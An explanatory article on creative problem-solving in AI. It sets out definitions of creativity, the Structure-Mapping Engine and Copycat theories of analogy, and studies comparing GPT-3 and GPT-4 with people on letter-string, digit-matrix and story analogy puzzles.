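# Creative problem-solving in AI systems, and how it is measured against human analogical reasoning

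## What creative problem-solving is and what counts as a new solution

Creative problem-solving means finding an answer when neither memory nor a known procedure supplies one. Long division does not require it, because anyone who follows the steps gets the answer. Psychologists have studied this ability in people since the first half of the twentieth century. Computer scientists have wanted it in machines since the beginning of artificial intelligence, which is often dated to the 1956 Dartmouth summer school. The proposal for the school named creativity, invention and discovery among its aims, according to *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009) by the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden.

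The question of what counts as a new solution has become pressing with language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text. They now solve many problems that people find hard, but they were trained on much of what people have written, so a clever answer may be one that somebody worked out years ago. Many tests that compare them with people use analogy, which means seeing that two situations share a pattern of relations even though their contents differ. People use analogy when they meet something unfamiliar, and an analogy puzzle, unlike a poem, can have a right answer.

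### New and useful

Suppose a screw in a cupboard hinge has worked loose and the screwdriver is missing. Borrowing a neighbour's screwdriver would fix the hinge, but anybody would do that. Probably nobody has tried poking at the screw with a carrot, but that wouldn't tighten it. Turning the screw with the edge of a coin works, and it is new to someone who has only ever used coins to buy things.

Only the coin passes the two-part test that psychologists call the standard definition of creativity, which requires a creative product to be both new and useful (some authors say "effective", "valuable" or "appropriate" instead of "useful"). In *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, Kim and Runco say that the article that set out the history of this definition is the most-cited paper in one of the field's leading journals. They propose combining scores for the two parts with a weighted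 geometric mean, which multiplies them instead of adding them as an ordinary average does. If the carrot gets 9 out of 10 for originality and 0 for usefulness, its ordinary average is 4.5, but its geometric mean is 0.

Some philosophers dispute the second part, the requirement that a creative product be useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) recounts a counterexample from Alison Hills and Alexander Bird, an elaborate torture device that kills its victims too quickly to torture them. It is useless even for its own purpose, yet arguably creative. Even if the counterexample holds for creativity in general, the usefulness requirement can stand for problem-solving, because a solution must solve the problem. Boden has at times added a third requirement, surprise. Patent law has a similar requirement, that an invention be not only useful and new but also not obvious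 to a person skilled in the field.

### New to whom, and new in what way

Boden distinguishes ideas that are new to the solver ("P-creative", for psychological) from ideas that are new to the world ("H-creative", for historical). Newton and Leibniz worked out calculus independently, so whichever of them came second was still P-creative. Any idea that is new to the world is also new to its solver, so Boden treats P-creativity as the thing to explain.

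Early AI programs provide examples of both. BACON, a family of programs begun in the 1970s, found Kepler's third law of planetary motion and Ohm's law from the kind of data the original scientists had used. The laws were already known, but new to the program. Another program designed a three-dimensional silicon chip that won a patent, which implies that the design was new to the world. Boden also repeats AI pioneer Seymour Papert's warning against the "superhuman human fallacy", which is declaring that a machine has failed because it cannot match Shakespeare, when most people cannot either.

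BACON's programmers knew exactly what they had put into it. Nobody knows exactly what went into a language model trained on a large share of the web. As a result, "new to the solver" has become the harder of the two standards to verify, even though it is easier to meet, and researchers have had to invent methods for detecting recall.

Boden's other distinction concerns how a new idea comes about, and it has three kinds:

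- Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. William Harvey's description of the heart as a pump is an example, and Boden places analogy in general here.
- Exploratory creativity finds something new inside an accepted way of thinking, which Boden calls a conceptual space: a set of elements with rules for putting them together. A chess player who finds a strong move that no one has played has explored the space without touching the rules.
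- Transformational creativity changes the rules, so that ideas become possible which were impossible before. Chemists had assumed that organic molecules were open strings of carbon atoms. Friedrich von Kekulé proposed that benzene is a closed ring, and a whole branch of chemistry followed.

The first kind has been studied the longest. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) traces this research to the mathematician Jacques Hadamard, who surveyed how famous mathematicians, scientists and composers described their thinking, and to the psychologist Sarnoff Mednick, who in 1962 built a test on the idea that creative people connect more distantly related things.

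The boundary between exploring a space and changing it is blurry. Even a small change to the rules permits something that was impossible before, and Boden concedes that someone has to judge whether a given change is superficial or fundamental. The scheme appeals to computer scientists because it translates into kinds of search. In *Universe of Thoughts* (2025), a framework for creative reasoning in language models, combination changes where the pieces of a solution come from, exploration changes the candidate solution under fixed rules, and transformation changes the rules that decide which solutions are admissible. *Disclosure and dissolution* (2026) criticizes the scheme's vocabulary for making it easy to classify whatever an AI does as "sophisticated search" and then as "not really creative".

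In 2009, Boden thought combination would be the hardest of the three kinds of creativity for machines, because apt combinations depend on vast everyday and cultural knowledge that no program had. Language models have since acquired much of that knowledge, and doubts about machine creativity now centre on transformation.

### How language models learn

A language model starts out as a network with billions of adjustable numbers, or parameters. Developers cut an enormous body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and have the network assign a probability to every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the parameters so that the token which really did come next gets a higher probability. In symbols, as Franceschelli and Musolesi set out in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, the probability of a text of T tokens is a product of such predictions:

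p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

The model writes by drawing a token from the predicted probabilities, adding it to the text and predicting again. A shorter second phase of training, called fine-tuning, usually follows the first. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces whole answers and the training makes highly rated ones more likely. The ratings may come from people or from a test of whether the answer is correct.

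Developers take this second phase much further with reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a long chain of working before they answer. A reasoning model still produces one token at a time, but it predicts each token from the text so far, including its own working, so it can note an intermediate result, or try an approach and abandon it. When the reward depends on a correct final answer, training can also favour working that no person ever wrote.

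AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, shows that a system that begins by imitating people can move beyond imitation. It learned first from 28.4 million moves in human games and then from about 100 million games against earlier versions of itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes its style of play as starkly unconventional by human standards. Go has a fixed board and a clear winner, though, so the parallel with open-ended problems is loose.

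### Three meanings of "it only recombines its training data"

This is the most common reason for doubting that language models solve anything creatively. People can mean different things by it, and evidence that refutes one version may not count against another.

One possible explanation for a model's correct answer is that it copied text it had seen, perhaps with the names changed. A correct answer to a problem whose solution appears nowhere in the training data counts against this, as does success on a familiar task with one convention altered so that the remembered answer would be wrong. Copying can no longer explain every correct answer, because models have contributed to proofs that did not exist before. AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports that in October 2026 models from OpenAI and Anthropic each disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how quickly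 computers can solve certain hard problems. Pagel's *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (2026) recounts that in November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with its model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. These results don't show whether a model copied its answer to a particular puzzle in a psychology test.

A second reading is that the model interpolates, filling in cases that lie between those in its training data. *There's no such thing as AI art*, an essay from the Institute of Art and Ideas, gives the popular version, that an AI merely averages its training data. A correct answer outside the range of the examples would be evidence against this reading. A student who has practised sums of up to five digits and then gets twenty-digit sums right has learned more than how to fill gaps. Franceschelli and Musolesi, who are sceptics about the deeper kinds of machine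 creativity, accept that language models already do this, which they call extrapolation. One of their examples is GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, which derived a new formula in theoretical physics by simplifying a set of expressions, spotting the pattern behind them and proposing the general form. In practice, this reading is hard to test because, when the training data cover most of the web, it is seldom clear where the known cases stop.

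The most serious reading is that a model may interpolate between its examples and extrapolate beyond them, but cannot form concepts outside those in which the examples are expressed. Franceschelli and Musolesi call this missing ability hyperpolation and link it to Boden's transformational creativity. According to Imperatrice's *« Les IA ne savent pas sauter »* (2026), Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, similarly holds that current models cannot make the intellectual "jump" to a new idea.

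Franceschelli and Musolesi argue that a model stays within human limits because it draws its words from a probability distribution learned from human language, even when it writes its own tools. This conclusion is stronger than the premise allows, because such a network gives some probability, however small, to any sequence of tokens, including the first statement of a concept nobody has had. The practical question is whether useful new concepts turn up often enough for anyone to pick them out. The training text also includes many examples of people changing the rules, such as the nineteenth-century geometers who dropped Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, and a model could learn the pattern of dropping an axiom to see what follows. Franceschelli and Musolesi also allow that fine-tuning might push a model away from the human pattern, and reasoning models get a great deal of fine-tuning.

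Even if the argument for the limit is weak, showing that models exceed it would take a concept that a model introduced, that its prompt did not contain, and that other people then found they needed. BACON shows why the prompt matters. Its programmers told it to look for mathematical relationships, starting with the simplest, but Boden points out that the great step taken by Galileo and his successors was to ask whether nature had any. Franceschelli and Musolesi would accept a new programming paradigm or a new non-Euclidean geometry as evidence, but they suspect that no systematic test is possible, because whoever designed it would have to make the conceptual leap first. A proof of a famous theorem is not enough by itself, because it may rest on a long and brilliant combination of old concepts instead of a new one, and one has to read it to find out.

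### Whether the maker's intention matters

Some philosophers would question whether an AI system can be creative at all, before considering any test. Berys Gaut gives the example of someone who trips in a studio and knocks over some paints, which spill across a canvas and form a beautiful, original picture. Gaut says this person has not been creative, because they did not mean to do it. Paul and Stokes, in *Attributing Creativity*, defend the more general claim that nothing is creative unless the right kind of process produced it. Elsewhere they argue that "creative" is a word of praise, and that nobody deserves praise for what they are not responsible for. On this view, if a language model intends nothing and understands nothing, its output can at best look creative. An older objection gives the credit to the programmer. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned computer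 had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything".

The usual reply is to judge the product alone. The psychologist Teresa Amabile holds that judges of creativity "shouldn't need to know where a product came from". *Creativity Reconsidered* (Pearson, Dennis and Cheong, 2026) argues that this view is too simple, since it would count the spilled paint as creative. According to the paper, people who call someone creative are crediting an ability to produce new and valuable things repeatedly and not at random. A stated intention is good evidence of that ability, but so is a long run of successes. This account rules out the paint, which was luck and will not happen twice, without requiring that the maker be conscious. It also weakens Lovelace's objection, because programmers generally cannot foresee what a large model will produce.

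Much of this dispute is about art, where the maker's experience may be part of what people value. *Why AI Cannot Replace the Transformative Power of Human Creativity* (Neuroscience News, 2026) describes Amit Zoran's "decoupling thesis", which is that AI separates the finished work from the personal growth that making it used to require. A tightened hinge can be judged without knowing anything about the solver's mind, by testing whether it holds and checking records to see whether anyone else has used the same trick. Boden thought that whether a computer could "really" be creative was a philosophical question with no answer in sight, and that research could continue without one.

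Whether a solution is new to its solver depends on how the solver reached it, because a copied answer can look exactly like a discovered one. The process also affects whether success will carry over to the next problem. In *AI Delivers Creative Output but Struggles with Thinking Processes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) ran eight experiments comparing people with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which predate OpenAI's reasoning models. The models beat the human participants at listing unusual uses for objects, finding a word that links three others and solving insight problems. They did worse at creative writing, at a task that required changing how they represented a problem and at picking the most creative idea from a set. Zhang and colleagues conclude that "non-creative mechanisms" probably explain the high scores. The data don't establish this, since a different way of reaching a good answer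 can still be creative, but the uneven results are a good reason to test the parts of the process separately. Nobody appears to have repeated the whole set of experiments on the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026.

### The parts of the process

Researchers have mostly studied creative problem-solving one part at a time. A single problem may need only two or three of these, in any order:

1. Matching one situation to another. The solver works out which parts and relations of a familiar situation, the source, correspond to those of an unfamiliar one, the target. The set of correspondences is the mapping.
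2. Recalling a useful source without a hint, and carrying its lesson over to the new problem.
3. Dropping a wrong reading of the problem, usually an assumption that the obvious wording brought with it.
4. Putting objects to unusual uses, as with the coin and the screw.
5. Producing many different ideas, so that there is something to choose from.
6. Working out an unfamiliar rule from a handful of examples.
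7. Checking the candidates, to find out which of them work and whether those that do are new or remembered.

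## How an analogy is worked out, in theory and in computer programs

Physicists once explained the hydrogen atom by comparing it with the solar system. People take this to mean that the electron goes round the nucleus as a planet goes round the sun, but they don't conclude that the nucleus is yellow like the sun. Matching one situation to another means carrying over some facts and ignoring most of the others, and researchers disagree about how people do this.

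Two accounts of how people work out analogies date from the early 1980s, and both became computer programs. According to the psychologist Dedre Gentner, people transfer facts from one situation to the other when those facts are connected to each other. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who developed the other account with Melanie Mitchell, thought that deciding how to describe the two situations was the harder task.

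### Structure-mapping theory

*Structure-Mapping* (Gentner, 1983) uses examples to show that the strength of an analogy doesn't depend on how much two things have in common overall. A battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to power something, whether or not both are cylindrical. Likewise, "3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4" is no better an analogy than "3 is to 6 as 200 is to 400", even though 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200.

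Gentner's theory therefore sorts a person's knowledge of a situation into four kinds of item:

- Objects, such as the sun and a planet.
- Attributes, which describe one object: YELLOW(sun).
- First-order relations, which connect two or more objects: ATTRACTS(sun, planet).
- Higher-order relations, which connect whole statements: CAUSE[ATTRACTS(sun, planet), REVOLVES-AROUND(planet, sun)].

To interpret an analogy, people pair the objects of the source with those of the target, drop the attributes and try to keep the relations. They prefer relations that belong to a connected system. This preference, which Gentner calls the systematicity principle, explains why people carry over "the sun is more massive than the planet" but not "the sun is hotter than the planet", which has the same form. Mass, unlike temperature, belongs to a system with attraction, distance and revolution. If the planet were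 more massive than the sun, the sun would revolve around the planet.

Two constraints keep a mapping consistent. Under one-to-one correspondence, each item in the source pairs with at most one item in the target, and the other way round. Under parallel connectivity, if two relations match, the things they connect must match as well. Donvito and Lieto (2026), in *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy*, write this second constraint as:

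Map(R(x₁, x₂)) = R′(y₁, y₂) ⇒ Map(x₁) = y₁ and Map(x₂) = y₂

If "the planet revolves around the sun" matches "the electron revolves around the nucleus", the planet has to pair with the electron and the sun with the nucleus.

These rules depend only on the form of the statements, not on their content. Gentner's reason was that an analogy could never tell people anything new if they carried over only what already seemed plausible. People decide separately, afterwards, whether to believe the result.

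In one set of Gentner's studies, people wrote interpretations of comparisons such as "A cigarette is like a time bomb", and judges classed each assertion as an attribute or a relation. Relations outnumbered attributes in these interpretations, but not in the same people's descriptions of single objects. People also rated a comparison as more apt when they had written more relational information about it. These results are good evidence that people favour relations over attributes, but weaker evidence about systematicity, which concerns the choice between one relation and another.

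### The Structure-Mapping Engine

Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner (1989), in *The Structure-Mapping Engine*, turned the theory into a program. In their main worked example, the source is water running through a pipe from a beaker to a vial, and the target is heat passing along a bar from hot coffee to an ice cube. All that the program has to go on is what its users type in, which in slightly simplified notation is:

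| Water flow (source) | Heat flow (target) |
|---|---|
| FLOW(beaker, vial, water, pipe) | FLOW(coffee, ice cube, heat, bar) |
| GREATER(PRESSURE(beaker), PRESSURE(vial)) | GREATER(TEMPERATURE(coffee), TEMPERATURE(ice cube)) |
| GREATER(DIAMETER(beaker), DIAMETER(vial)) | |
| CAUSE(GREATER(PRESSURE(beaker), PRESSURE(vial)), FLOW(beaker, vial, water, pipe)) | |
| LIQUID(water) | LIQUID(coffee) |
| FLAT-TOP(water) | FLAT-TOP(coffee) |

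The program receives the columns as separate lists, with nothing to show which lines belong together. The heat list contains no CAUSE statement, so it gives no reason for the heat flow.

The Engine begins with local matches. Relations and attributes can pair only with others of the same name, so GREATER can pair with GREATER but not with FLOW. PRESSURE, DIAMETER and TEMPERATURE are functions, which turn an object into a quantity. Functions with different names can pair if the statements containing them pair, so TEMPERATURE can pair with either of the others. Objects pair only when they fill the same slot in statements that already match. Matching the two FLOW statements therefore pairs the beaker with the coffee and the water with the heat, while matching the two LIQUID statements pairs the water with the coffee. This step produces 14 candidate pairs, some of which contradict each other.

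Next, the Engine combines the pairs into the largest sets that satisfy both constraints. It finds three:

- The pressure mapping pairs pressure with temperature and one flow with the other.
- The diameter mapping pairs diameter with temperature.
- The liquid mapping pairs the water with the coffee, because both are flat-topped liquids.

The FLOW match would fit the diameter mapping equally well, but the Engine groups it with the pressure mapping because a CAUSE statement in the water list links the pressure difference to the flow.

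The Engine then looks for source statements that connect to a mapping but have no counterpart in the target. For the pressure mapping it finds the CAUSE statement, and putting in the paired names gives:

CAUSE(GREATER(TEMPERATURE(coffee), TEMPERATURE(ice cube)), FLOW(coffee, ice cube, heat, bar))

In words, the inference is that heat flows from the coffee to the ice cube because the coffee is hotter. This causal link was not in the input. It is still only a conjecture, which other programs have to check. The diameter and liquid mappings yield no inferences. If the heat list had also lacked its FLOW statement, the Engine would have inferred the flow too, with placeholders for what was flowing and what it flowed through.

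Finally, the Engine scores the mappings. Each match between statements receives some evidence and passes 80% of it down to the matches between their parts. Two pieces of evidence a and b for the same pair combine as 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). The beaker–coffee pair gets 0.57 from the pressure–temperature match, 0.57 from the diameter–temperature match and 0.63 from the flow match, which combine to 1 − (0.43 × 0.43 × 0.37), or 0.93. The pipe–bar pair gets evidence only from the flow match, so it scores 0.63. A mapping's score is the sum over its pairs: 5.99 for pressure, 3.94 for diameter and 2.44 for liquid. The Engine implements systematicity by passing evidence down, because a pair then gains from every layer of matching structure above it.

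Falkenhainer and colleagues chose the numerical weights themselves. They had not systematically tested how much the rankings depend on these weights, though early trials suggested not much. They had run the program on more than 40 analogies, most of which took a few seconds. The program does badly on lists of unconnected facts of the same kind, because N such facts can be paired up in N factorial ways, which is 3,628,800 for ten facts. Connections between the facts rule out most of those pairings before the program has to consider them.

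### Letter strings and Copycat

Hofstadter's puzzles use strings of letters, so solving them requires no physics. If abc changes to abd, how should ijk change in the same way? According to *The Copycat Project* (Hofstadter and Mitchell, 1995), almost everyone answers ijl. They see the change as "replace the rightmost letter with its successor", meaning the next letter of the alphabet. Someone who sees it as "replace the rightmost letter with d" gets ijd, but few people suggest that answer, and even they find it less compelling than ijl.

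The successor rule fails for xyz because z is the last letter of the alphabet, so the solver has to describe either the change or the strings differently. Describing the change as "replace the rightmost letter with d" gives xyd. The solver can instead match the strings in reverse. The string abc starts with the first letter of the alphabet and xyz ends with the last, so a can correspond to z, and c to x. Starting from z, the string runs backwards through the alphabet, so "successor" becomes "predecessor" and x changes to w. The resulting answer, wyz, preserves much more of the original pattern than xyd does.

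Hofstadter and Mitchell call the replacement of one concept by a related one a slippage. In the answer wyz, "rightmost" has slipped to "leftmost" and "successor" to "predecessor". They hold that good slippages happen only under pressure from the problem. The string ijk gives no reason to read it backwards, and a solver who did so would answer hjk, an answer they find bizarre.

A third puzzle falls between these two. If aabc changes to aabd, what happens to ijkk? Literally replacing the last letter with its successor gives ijkl, which strikes most people as crude because it splits the pair of k's. Many prefer ijll, where "letter" has slipped to "group of letters". People who also take the doubled a into account tend to match aa with kk, read the second string backwards and answer hjkk.

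Copycat, the program that Hofstadter and Mitchell built for these puzzles, has three main parts. The Slipnet is a network of about 60 concepts, such as successor, leftmost and opposite. The shorter the link between two concepts, the more easily Copycat can substitute one for the other. The Workspace contains the letters and the descriptions the program has attached to them so far. The Coderack is a pool of codelets, small pieces of code that each do one job, such as grouping two identical letters. Copycat picks the next codelet at random, with better odds for more urgent ones.

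On the ijkk puzzle, Copycat starts with little more than the letters. One codelet may link the two k's as identical, and another may then group them. A third may propose matching kk with aa, since both are doubled letters. They are at opposite ends of their strings, so the match requires "leftmost" to slip to "rightmost". Accepting the match activates the concept "opposite", which shortens all the links of that type in the Slipnet. One of these links joins "successor" and "predecessor", so a slippage between them becomes more likely. The concepts activated by what the program has found also affect what it looks for next.

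Copycat also has to abandon descriptions. Rival descriptions compete, and the stronger usually wins. How reliably it wins depends on a quantity called temperature, which falls as the descriptions in the Workspace come to fit together. If one object is twice as prominent as another, a codelet at a middling temperature is twice as likely to go to it. At a high temperature the codelet is almost equally likely to go to either object, and at a low temperature it is much more than twice as likely to go to the prominent one. A dead end, such as needing a successor for z, can raise the temperature again, and the program then dismantles parts of the old description. Hofstadter and Mitchell later realized that the final temperature of a run also gives a rough rating of the answer, with a low temperature indicating a good one.

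They meant the alphabet to stand in for richer subjects, with "successor" representing a relation such as "parent of" or "neighbour of". They left out the shapes and sounds of letters, and any words the strings might spell. A solver therefore needs very little knowledge, and almost all the difficulty is in finding a good description.

### The dispute over hand-written descriptions

Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992), in *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, argued that programs like the Structure-Mapping Engine skip the hard part of analogy, which is deciding how to describe each situation, because people write the descriptions for them. They made the same criticism of BACON, the program that rediscovered Kepler's third law. In their view, perceiving a situation and matching it to another cannot be separated even in principle, because a solver's description of a situation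 depends on what that situation is compared with.

The water-flow example shows how much the result can depend on the descriptions typed into the program. Without the CAUSE statement in the water list, FLOW could join either the pressure mapping or the diameter mapping. Both would then score 5.99, and neither would produce an inference. The Engine's defenders can fairly answer that anyone who understands water flow knows that pressure drives it, and that this is the knowledge an analogy should transfer. Including FLOW in the heat list is harder to defend, because whoever wrote it had already decided that heat moves from one place to another, which is a large part of what the analogy is supposed to teach.

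The choice of predicates also matters. Forbus, Gentner and colleagues (1998) give an example in *Analogy just looks like high level perception*, their reply to Hofstadter's group. The Engine cannot match LOUDER(Fred, Gina) with BIGGER(Bruno, Peewee), because the names differ. If somebody rewrites them as GREATER(LOUDNESS(Fred), LOUDNESS(Gina)) and GREATER(SIZE(Bruno), SIZE(Peewee)), they match. Forbus and colleagues prefer to have the program break a relation into parts when a match fails, and so they concede that redescription is part of making an analogy.

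They reject the claim that describing and matching are inseparable. The lungs and the circulation depend on each other, yet physiologists have learned a great deal by studying them separately. They also cite an experiment in which people compared an ambiguous figure with one of two others. People who saw it beside a three-pronged figure said that both had three prongs, and those who saw it beside a four-pronged figure said that both had four. Hofstadter's group could claim this as support, since the comparison changed what people saw. But a system that alternates between describing and matching, using each match to guide what it looks for next, could behave in the same way.

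PHINEAS, a program that Falkenhainer built around the Engine, worked this way. In one run, it received a description of the temperature changes when a hot brick is put into cold water, which it could not explain because it had no theory of heat. It retrieved a stored case in which flowing liquid evened out two pressures, used the Engine to match pressure with temperature, and proposed a new process that resembled liquid flow. To find a path for the heat, it derived from its general knowledge that an immersed object touches the liquid, so the contact could serve as the path. Finally, it tested whether the new theory reproduced the original observations.

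Forbus and colleagues argue that Copycat is hand-coded too, because its designers chose in advance which concepts could slip into which, and how easily. They ask what "Mercury, Venus, Earth" should change to if abc changes to abd. The answer is "Mercury, Venus, Mars", and the Engine could find it from separate descriptions of the alphabet and the planets. Copycat could find it only if somebody had already linked "next in the alphabet" with "next from the sun". Burns (1995), in a review of Hofstadter's book on these programs, likewise noted that a designer has to write the codelets beforehand.

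PHINEAS is the strongest example in the reply, because matching did help that program build a new description. But it does not fully answer the objection, because its makers chose the terms used to describe the brick and to state its general knowledge of physics. Forbus and colleagues count 88 relations in one PHINEAS problem against 15 in a simple Copycat problem, but a larger description is not necessarily one that the program built itself. Copycat also starts with letters that someone has already identified, so the complaint about hand-written input applies to both programs. The stronger claim, that building descriptions cannot be separated from comparing them, looks doubtful, since Mitchell's own 1993 analysis of Copycat separates the parts of the program that do each.

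### What a good test should vary

If Gentner is right, a test should vary the objects and the relations independently. A far analogy changes the objects and keeps the relations. In a cross-mapping, matching by objects conflicts with matching by relations. For example, in one picture a robot repairs something, and in another a man repairs a robot. Matching by appearance pairs the two robots, while matching by role pairs the first robot with the man. Forbus and colleagues report that people can do either but do not mix the two, and that they usually prefer to match by role. A test of systematicity should instead vary how well connected the relations in the source are. Falkenhainer and colleagues cite an experiment in which a connected source helped eight-year-olds, but not five-year-olds, with difficult mappings.

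A test based on Copycat's letter-string problems could keep the example fixed and vary how poorly the obvious description fits the target. If the example is abc changing to abd, the target ijk needs no redescription, ppqqrrss can be treated as a sequence of pairs, srqp runs backwards, and xyz breaks the obvious rule because z has no successor. A good solver should redescribe xyz but not ijk, so a test needs both kinds of item.

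Such a test is hard to score. Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025), in *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*, point out that someone who turns lmn into lmd has applied a valid rule, though a more literal one than the rule that gives lmo. Marking lmd wrong would treat it the same as a random string. One could use people's most common answer as the standard, but Hofstadter objected to judging a model by how closely it imitates the average person. Gentner's group, by contrast, tests its programs against experiments with people, and the comparisons of language models with people follow that tradition.

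Given the dispute over descriptions, testers can also vary how much of the describing they do themselves. A solver given a list of predicates has little to do except match them, while one given a story must also find the relations. Language models can take the story as ordinary text, but unlike the Engine, they do not produce a readable list of the relations they used.

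## Language models and people on the same analogy puzzles

In 2022, GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, outscored university students on several kinds of analogy puzzle. Other researchers then made small changes to the puzzles, such as shuffling the alphabet or moving the empty cell in a grid. People coped with most of these changes, but GPT-3 and its successor GPT-4 often did not. Researchers still disagree about whether the models failed at analogy or at another skill the altered puzzles required, such as counting.

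### Where GPT-3 beat people

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Webb, Holyoak and Lu gave GPT-3 four kinds of analogy puzzle without training it on any of them. One kind was the digit matrix, a three-by-three grid of numbers with the last cell empty. In an easy matrix, the rows are 2 3 4, 3 4 5 and 4 5 _, and the answer is 6. In a harder one, the third cell of each row contains all the digits from the other two. They modelled the format on Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test that uses shapes, and invented it so that it could not have been in GPT-3's training data. GPT-3 scored above the average of 40 students at the University of California, Los Angeles on every type of matrix, although the best student solved them all.

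They also wrote letter-string problems like the ones Copycat solves. In harder versions, the target differs from the source in form as well as letters. It may consist of doubled letters, run backwards, or have an x after every letter. GPT-3 beat the average of 57 students, mainly because it did better on the simplest problems, in which only the letters differ. It also did well on puzzles that carry a change from letters over to words, such as "if a b c changes to a b d, what does cold cool warm change to?", where the natural answer is "cold cool hot".

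Webb and colleagues used four existing sets of questions to test analogies between words, such as "body is to feet as table is to what?" GPT-3 matched or outperformed people on three sets and did slightly worse on the fourth. The 57 people who answered the main set were online workers, not students.

Students did better than GPT-3 at matching stories by analogy. Each problem had a source story and two candidates. Both candidates had the same characters and similar events, but only one shared the source's pattern of cause and effect. In one source story, a teacher sets fire to the principal's office because the principal has raised his own pay and refused to raise hers. In the correct match, a sailor blows up the captain's cabin because the captain is taking a holiday and won't let the crew take one. In the wrong match, the sailor tries to blow up the cabin out of impatience, and the captain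 announces his holiday afterwards. *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models* (Inani, Kabra and colleagues, 2025) reports that on far analogies like this one, the 54 students chose correctly about 85% of the time and GPT-3 67%. With so few stories, GPT-3's score was not clearly better than guessing, though GPT-4 did better in a first trial.

Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy. They also noted that GPT-3 tended to be less accurate on the same puzzles as the students. Across 41 kinds of letter-string problem, the correlation between GPT-3's accuracy and the students' was 0.70, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Across the kinds of digit matrix, it was 0.39. GPT-3 did worse on letter strings when the researchers left out the opening line "Let's try to complete the pattern" or wrote the problem as a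 full sentence, though they reported that it stayed within the students' range.

de Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) repeated three of these experiments with Mixtral-8x7B, a model that anyone can download. They confirmed the results for matrices and stories, but Mixtral did not beat people on letter strings.

### Shuffling the alphabet

Letter-string puzzles have been in print since the 1980s, and several websites discuss them. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that GPT-3 might therefore have been recalling such puzzles. They also suggested that GPT-3 and people had trouble with the same puzzles because people post fewer solutions to the ones they find hard, which leaves a model with fewer examples to learn from.

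To make recall useless, Hodel and West put the letters of the alphabet in a random order and printed the new order above each puzzle:

xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse

They also made the steps larger, so a letter might change to the letter two places later instead of the next one. In one puzzle, q a h v changes to q a h m, and the solver has to work out what k w b f changes to.

1. In the new alphabet, q, a, h and v stand side by side, so the first string is a plain run of letters, like m n o p in the usual order.
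2. Only the last letter changes, from v to m. After v come g and then m, so the rule is "move the last letter two places along".
3. The target, k w b f, is also a plain run, and its last letter is f.
4. After f come z and then t, so the answer is k w b t.

In the usual alphabet, m comes nine letters before v, but no letter comes nine before f, so a solver who falls back on that alphabet finds no answer. Someone who reads the change literally, as "replace the last letter with m", gets k w b m.

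GPT-3 solved fewer than one in ten puzzles in four of the six types, including the type above. It did about as well as before on the other two, removing a repeated letter and putting letters in order. Hodel and West point out that a solver can do both using only the letters already in the string. The 121 students they tested at the University of Washington performed at a similar level throughout. Webb had seen the new puzzles before the students took them and had expected people to struggle too.

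GPT-3 also did worse on most types of puzzle when the alphabet was in its normal order and only the step was larger, so the shuffled alphabet was not the only difficulty. Hodel and West did not conclude that a model that scores lower than people cannot reason. They note that adults would beat children on these puzzles, but nobody would infer that children cannot reason by analogy. They tested the students to check that the altered puzzles were fair.

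In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) altered the alphabet used in analogy puzzles by moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters out of place, and in some puzzles replaced the letters with symbols. They tested 263 people recruited online, along with GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On the simplest problems, averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People scored about the same on every alphabet, while the models did worse as the alphabet became less familiar and worst with symbols.

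The models did not simply misunderstand the instructions. When Lewis and Mitchell gave GPT-4 an alphabet and asked which letter came next, it was right every time. When they asked which letter came before, it was right 97% of the time, even when letters had been moved.

People outperformed GPT-4 by much less on harder letter strings. When the target differed from the source in one further way, such as running backwards, people scored 36% and GPT-4 scored 27%. With three such differences, people scored 26% and GPT-4 scored 20%. Solving these harder puzzles requires finding a new description of the target, which is what Hofstadter designed letter strings to study. So the clearest evidence that people are more robust than GPT-4 comes from the puzzles where the solver least needs to redescribe the target.

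### Moving the blank and rewriting the stories

Lewis and Mitchell also altered the digit matrices and the stories, and compared new groups of people with GPT-4:

| Puzzle | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Digit matrix, blank in the last cell | 72% | 81% |
| Digit matrix, blank in a random cell | 77% | 48% |
| Matrix with symbols instead of digits | 70% | 79% |
| Stories, correct match listed first | 78% | 100% |
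| Stories, correct match listed second | 78% | 72% |
| Stories, correct match paraphrased | 70% | 72% |

Moving the blank lowered the scores of both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 by 33 percentage points, but people had no trouble with it. GPT-4 could interpret the layout, since it correctly located the blank in all nine positions of a test grid. One possible explanation is that language models are trained to predict the next piece of text, which is all they have to do when the blank is in the last cell. A blank in the middle requires them to fill a gap using cells that come after it.

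Replacing digits with symbols had little effect, which is evidence against the simplest kind of copying, because memorized sequences of digits would not help a model solve a grid of symbols. GPT-4 seems to have learned something general about these grids, but could apply it reliably only when the question came in a convenient form.

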